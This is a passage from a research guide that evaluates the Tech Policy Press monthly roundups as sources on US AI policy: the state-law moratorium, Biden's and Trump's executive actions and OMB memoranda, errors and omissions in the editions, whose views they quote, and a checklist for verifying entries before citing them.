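| May 2025 | House passes H.R. 1 with a ten-year moratorium, 215–214 | May: first themed section |
| June 2025 | Cruz ties the moratorium to broadband money | June: second themed section |
| July 1, 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium, 99–1 | June: end of the same section; July: short item |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan links federal funding to states' AI rules | July: first themed section |
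| August 2025 | Cruz says he will revive the moratorium | August: one line |
| September 2025 | Baumgartner's five-year bill, H.R. 5388 | September: introduction and bill list |
| October 2025 | None | No entry |
| November 2025 | Trump asks for a moratorium in the defense bill | November: short item |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | December: first themed section |

Reading the editions in sequence shows the order in which people objected. A summary written after December would probably say, accurately, that Congress refused twice and the president then acted alone, but it would leave out that order. The 17 Republican governors wrote before the Senate vote, when the provision still had a good chance of passing. Their letter makes the 99–1 result less surprising after the near party-line vote in the House. DeSantis also opposed the federal effort in November, before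 the president signed the order.

### In the executive branch: from Biden's order to Trump's memoranda

Executive actions are harder to follow than bills because their names and numbers change more often. The starting point is Biden's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence," which *October 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan and Lau, 2023) covers in its first themed section without giving the order's number, 14110. The order directed NIST to develop standards for testing AI tools before their release and the Commerce Department to write guidance on labeling AI-generated content. It also assigned work to dozens of other agencies.

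Before the order, sixteen members of Congress had written to Biden asking him to include the principles of his AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the order "a real step forward" but still wanted legislation. Cruz said it "marks a retreat in U.S. leadership." Both reappear in the 2025 editions, Cruz as the moratorium's main Senate sponsor and Wiley as a critic of Trump's December order.

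The October edition, published on November 2, 2023, missed an announcement from the day before. Patlan and Lau wrote that OMB was "expected" to release guidance for federal agencies in early November, but according to the law firm Mintz (2023), the White House had announced the draft on November 1. Although the June 2025 edition covered an event from the morning of its publication, the date at the top of an edition is only the latest possible cut-off, and the real one can be at least a day earlier.

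Patlan and Lau covered the guidance in the November edition, as they had promised. Besides governance, the draft covered ways to encourage useful applications of AI and manage the risks. Three industry associations, including NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce, had concerns about the executive order behind the draft, such as the short time allowed for public feedback. The advocacy groups Fight for the Future and the Algorithmic Justice League started a project to help people comment on the draft.

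The draft had no memorandum number yet, so the best search term is its title, "Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) cited the draft by that title and by its place in the Federal Register (volume 88, page 75,625, November 3, 2023). Its comment letter is dated December 8, three days after the deadline.

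The December edition covers the responses to the consultation. EPIC's *December 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024), an extract that the group posted on its website, lists EPIC, the ACLU, the Brennan Center for Justice, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and others among those who sent comments. Many of them wanted OMB to improve the minimum practices that agencies would have to follow. This is more useful than the November reactions because it ties named groups to a particular document and deadline, so a historian can look up what they submitted.

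OMB issued the final version on March 28, 2024, as Memorandum M-24-10, with the same title as the draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* (2024). The March 2024 edition is the first to check, then April's in case the memorandum missed the cut-off. Tech Policy Press' *A Big Week for AI Policy in the Biden Administration*, a separate article, describes the minimum standards that the memorandum set for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, so the January 2025 edition comes next. If a title search fails, a reader can work backward through the links at the foot of each page. The April 2025 page, for example, links to March 2025. The links sometimes skip a month. The November 2025 page, for instance, lists October, August and July.

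*April 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) returns to the policy with two new OMB memoranda, M-25-21 on agencies' use of AI and M-25-22 on buying it, both of which it mislabels "Executive Order." The old title is gone, and the special rules now apply to "high-impact" AI, so a search for "rights-impacting" would miss them. The new memoranda keep special procedures for the riskier uses and the chief AI officers whom agencies were recruiting in November 2023, but they cover fewer systems, relax the duties to manage risk and encourage agencies to invest in "American-Made AI."

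Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the memoranda maintained "core AI governance requirements" but wasn't sure how faithfully agencies would carry them out. Venzke said the ACLU would push for stronger safeguards where the administration had weakened them.

| Date | Event | Edition to open |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 |
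| November 1, 2023 | White House announces the OMB draft | November 2023 |
| December 5, 2023 | Comment period closes | December 2023 |
| March 28, 2024 | OMB issues the final memorandum, M-24-10 | March 2024, then April 2024 |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | January 2025 |
| April 2025 | White House releases M-25-21 and M-25-22 | April 2025 |

The monthly entries include details that two later summaries omit. Hart and colleagues give Biden's order and the OMB draft one line each in the highlights of their review of 2023, and mention no objectors there. JD Supra's *AI Legal Watch* (2026) describes the revocation as "eliminating prior AI safety requirements," which leaves out that the Trump administration kept the chief AI officers and part of the risk procedures for the government's own use of AI. The April 2025 edition is the better source on this point. It also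 shows that two civil society groups were cautiously positive about the new memoranda, three months before both attacked the Action Plan.

### Who cites the series

There is little evidence that others use the Roundup as a source. EPIC's extract is about comments that EPIC itself had sent to OMB. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, noted on its website that Patlan and Lau had mentioned its report on AI and monopoly in the November 2023 edition. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a page by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), only lists that month's edition, which includes the group's lawsuit against the New York police. All three groups were drawing attention to coverage of their own work. The American chamber of commerce in Norway had no such reason to repost the opening of the November 2023 edition as business news, so at least one organization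 found the digest useful for its members. None of the four cites an edition as evidence for a claim about policy. Searching a scholarly index for the titles of individual editions could show whether academics do.

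## How to check an entry and allow for what is left out

The Roundup's known mistakes are mostly small, and a reader can find nearly all of them by comparing two editions or looking up a bill number. Omissions are harder to notice, because an edition doesn't list what its authors considered and dropped.

### Errors and how to find them

The most troublesome error is a wrong bill number. In June 2023, Patlan and colleagues reported that a Senate committee had approved the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA), which would let news publishers bargain jointly with the big platforms, but they gave its number as S. 673. That was the bill's number in the previous Congress, as the heading of U.S. Congress' *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2021* (2021) shows. Patlan and colleagues had given the correct number, S. 1094, in the April edition. The official record of U.S.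 Congress' *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2023* (2023) has that number and an introduction date of March 30, 2023.

A reader who looks up S. 673 in the 118th Congress will find a bill on small-business loans for nonprofit child care providers, which the Congressional Record (2023) lists for March 7, and will notice the mistake at once. The mistake is harder to notice if the reader finds the old JCPA, which has the right name and many of the same supporters. A historian could easily quote that expired bill and credit it to the wrong senators. John Thune, Dianne Feinstein and Mazie Hirono helped introduce the 2021 bill but not the 2023 one. The old record also contains two texts, because the committee replaced the whole bill before reporting it in November 2022.

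The April 2023 edition probably misstates Bill Gates's position on pausing AI development. Patlan and colleagues name him with Elon Musk among the technology leaders who called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Musk signed the open letter calling for the pause, but Gates is better known for doubting that it would help. Readers can check the letter's list of signatories and Gates's interviews from that April, and should not cite the edition for his position until they have.

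Dates are easier to check. The caption of the photograph at the top of the June 2023 edition dates a House science committee hearing to "Thursday, July 22, 2023," three weeks after the edition came out. July 22 was a Saturday that year and June 22 was a Thursday, so the caption almost certainly has the wrong month, as one date in the June 2024 edition does. This error is harmless because the date is impossible, but it's worth checking the weekday in every caption.

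Some figures don't match between editions. In April 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee "issued 23 recommendations," and in June it released its first report, with 24 proposed actions. These could be two versions of the same advice, and a reader who treated them as separate might count 47 proposals. To find out, a reader would have to check the committee's own documents.

Misspelled names do little harm. Patlan and colleagues misspell Marco Rubio's first name as "Mario" in March 2023, one bullet after spelling it correctly, and drop the last letter of Yvette Clarke's name in May. A search for the correct spelling will miss these entries, but readers won't be misled about who introduced the bill. The word "sponsored" causes more trouble. The June edition describes the National AI Commission Act as sponsored by Ken Buck, Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, in that order. A House bill has only one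 sponsor, in this case Lieu, a Democrat, and Buck and Eshoo were cosponsors. Anyone who counted AI bills by the party of the first person listed would count this one as Republican.

A summary can also be accurate and still leave out something important. In June 2023, Patlan and colleagues describe the Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act as a bill about telling people when a federal agency uses an automated system. According to Lenhart, the bill would also require agencies to let people appeal certain decisions made with such systems, which is arguably its stronger half. The entry on Section 230 says that generative AI would not qualify for legal immunity, but the text Lenhart reproduces makes one exception, for the provision that protects companies when they remove objectionable material in good faith.

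### How many bills are missing

The June 2023 bill list has three entries on AI. It can usefully be compared with Mintz's *AI Legislation*, a law firm's list of AI bills in the 118th Congress, taken from Congress's public database. Each chamber numbers its bills in order of introduction, so a reader can use the numbers to pick out the four Senate bills and three House bills from June. Two of the seven are versions of the same intelligence bill, so there are six separate proposals.

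| Proposal | Mainly about AI? | Roundup, June 2023 | Mintz | Lenhart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG Act (S. 1865) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Disclosure Act (H.R. 3831) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence authorization (S. 2103, H.R. 3932) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
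| State Department authorization (S. 2043) | No | No | Yes | No |

So the Roundup includes half of the proposals and three of the four that were mainly about AI. The missing one, U.S. Congress' *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (2023), dates from June 5 and would have required a disclaimer on all generative AI output. It was well enough known that Mintz (2023) listed it first among three developments in a report to clients on June 12.

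The other two are large bills that contain AI provisions, which a digest can easily miss. The Senate's intelligence bill would have set up a way for companies and outside researchers to warn the government about security and biosecurity risks from AI systems. The State Department bill would have created a task force on disinformation made with AI. The June edition mentions neither provision.

However, the law firm's list is also selective. In September 2023, Mintz (2023) said that more than 100 bills in that Congress mentioned artificial intelligence, but that it had listed only those mainly about regulating AI or creating significant AI programs or policies. Salon (2023) had reported nearly 70 bills touching on AI by mid-June. The two totals suggest that members introduced ten or more such bills in a typical month, so the June list probably covers less than a third of them. Many no doubt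 mentioned AI only in passing.

Lenhart's list has five of the six June proposals. It also includes two June platform bills that Patlan and colleagues covered without connecting them to AI. She explains what she left out, including bills on copyright, semiconductors, financial services and the workforce, and warns that she was probably missing other proposals. In the excerpt posted by the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, she credits Tech Policy Press with helping her start the list, so it isn't fully independent of the Roundup's publisher. It also has mistakes, such as listing the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons as a Republican from Maine.

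### Digests and databases

Research databases have stricter rules but may not cover the relevant bills. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe a collection of AI laws and policies built at Georgetown and Purdue universities. A document qualifies if it deals "directly and substantively" with AI, whether or not it uses the term. One annotator reads the document and decides which of 77 labels apply, such as "bias" or "evaluation," and a second reviews the result. AGORA also splits huge bills into their separate AI provisions, which would help with the kind of bill that the June edition missed.

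At its launch in July 2024, AGORA had 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were all or part of a federal law or regulation. The team had started with adopted measures, so the early collection was a poor test of one month's new bills, most of which never pass. Its labels also involve judgment. When two separate pairs of annotators labeled the same 21 documents, their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but was as low as 0.43 for some labels.

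Brown University's AISLE portal comes closer to a full list of bills. It gathers AI bills from Congress and all 50 states through LegiScan, and by early 2026 trained students had assessed around 100 of them using a set of 159 questions. However, the portal is meant for pending legislation, and the bills from June 2023 lapsed in January 2025, so a historian should first check that it still has them.

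A database gives the total number of bills, which a reader needs to judge whether three AI bills in a month is a lot and whether those three are typical. It can also show what happened to a bill later. A monthly edition keeps details that a database may overwrite. Patlan and colleagues record that a Senate committee approved the TAG Act by 10 votes to 1 on June 14, 2023, while Mintz's list gives only the latest step, the bill's placement on the Senate calendar that August. The June edition also covers a civil rights letter, an advisory report and a dispute over news publishers, which a search for AI bills would not find. The digest is the better source for what people in Washington were arguing about that month.

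### Whose views appear

The table counts the voices in the AI sections of March, April and June 2023, excluding the reading lists. A voice is anyone the section names as testifying, commenting or publishing on AI. A spokesperson and their organization count together as one voice per edition, as does a joint letter or statement. Members of the National AI Advisory Committee count with the government, although they come from outside it.

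| Type | March | April | June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and its advisers | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Companies, executives and business groups | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Advocacy groups | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Universities and think tanks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 6 | 23 |

Business and advocacy groups have five voices each, which is perhaps surprising for authors who work with public interest foundations. But the count overstates how much coverage business gets. Two of the business voices are Scott Crowder of IBM and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Patlan and colleagues mention only that they appeared at a House hearing, not what they said there. One of the advocacy voices in June is a letter from more than 60 organizations, which gets a full paragraph, while Google and Meta appear that month in a single sentence of the introduction.

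No one in the three sections argues that AI should go entirely unregulated, and the companies and business groups that state a position all accept some regulation. In March, the US Chamber of Commerce's AI commission proposed rules based on risk, while emphasizing benefits such as monitoring patients and mapping wildfires. The Chamber's David Hirschmann argued that "for Americans to reap the benefits of AI, people must trust it." In April, Microsoft welcomed a Commerce Department agency's request for comment on how to make AI systems trustworthy, and OpenAI said that powerful systems "should be subject to rigorous safety evaluations."

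The AI sections may include fewer industry objections because of their subject matter, not bias. They were mostly about hearings, broad frameworks and requests for comment, which gave companies less to oppose. In the June section on competition and news publishing, where critics had particular bills to oppose, Patlan and colleagues report objections from the Chamber, NetChoice, TechNet and the R Street Institute alongside the views of the bills' supporters.

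The reading lists are even more one-sided. None of the three includes anything by a company's employee. The June list includes an article in which Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press and Paul Barrett of New York University urge Chuck Schumer to "be wary of advice from big tech companies." The March list does include a piece by Luke Hogg of the Lincoln Network, who thought AI could strengthen or harm democracy, depending largely on open-source technology.

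### The treatment of extinction risk

In May 2023 Sam Altman and other technology executives and AI researchers signed a statement calling on society to reduce the "risk of extinction" from AI. Patlan and colleagues give it one sentence in the introduction to that month's roundup. Their AI section is about federal agencies, with a good deal on civil rights, and all the reactions in it come from civil rights, consumer and human rights groups. The brief mention may be partly due to timing, since the statement came out on May 30 and the edition on June 1. But the June roundup mentions existential risk only in its reading list, through the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager's view that discrimination by AI was the more pressing concern.

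The authors may have written about what their clients cared about. Foundations and nonprofits that work on technology policy often fund or do civil rights work, and the choice of reactions and reading fits that well.

The other explanation is that they wrote about what the government was doing. The agencies that issued statements on AI that spring already had legal powers over discrimination and fraud. The extinction statement was a private declaration that proposed no particular policy.

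Two bills introduced in the same week of late April 2023 offer a partial test, because the April and May editions mention neither. One would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, and its omission, on its own, looks like evidence for the first explanation. The other, the ASSESS AI Act, called for a task force on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. If the authors had been choosing bills to please civil rights groups, they would very likely have included it.

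The lists may also include more about long-term risk than their wording suggests. Lenhart thought Congress proposed some commissions and reports partly to deal with long-term or existential threats. She includes the National AI Commission Act among these proposals, and its text mentions "long-term guardrails," but the June entry refers only to AI's "risks."

The government's agenda seems to explain the subjects of the AI sections, while the authors' professional circles better explain whose reactions they collected. The two influences are hard to separate because the Biden administration and the advocacy groups shared many concerns. Either way, these editions hardly mention extinction risk, but that is weak evidence that Washington was ignoring it.

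### Checks before citing an entry

1. Open the link behind the entry and cite that document for the fact. Cite the Roundup for the reaction or for the attention an event received.
2. Look up the bill by number in the right Congress, and make sure that the title, sponsor and date match.
3. Read the bill's text before describing what it would do.
4. Compare any date with the weekday and with the edition's own publication date.
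5. If the entry puts a person on one side of a dispute, find the signature or the statement.
6. Look for the same item in the editions before and after, where a number or a count may differ.
7. Search a full database before writing that a month had only a few AI bills, or none on a given subject.
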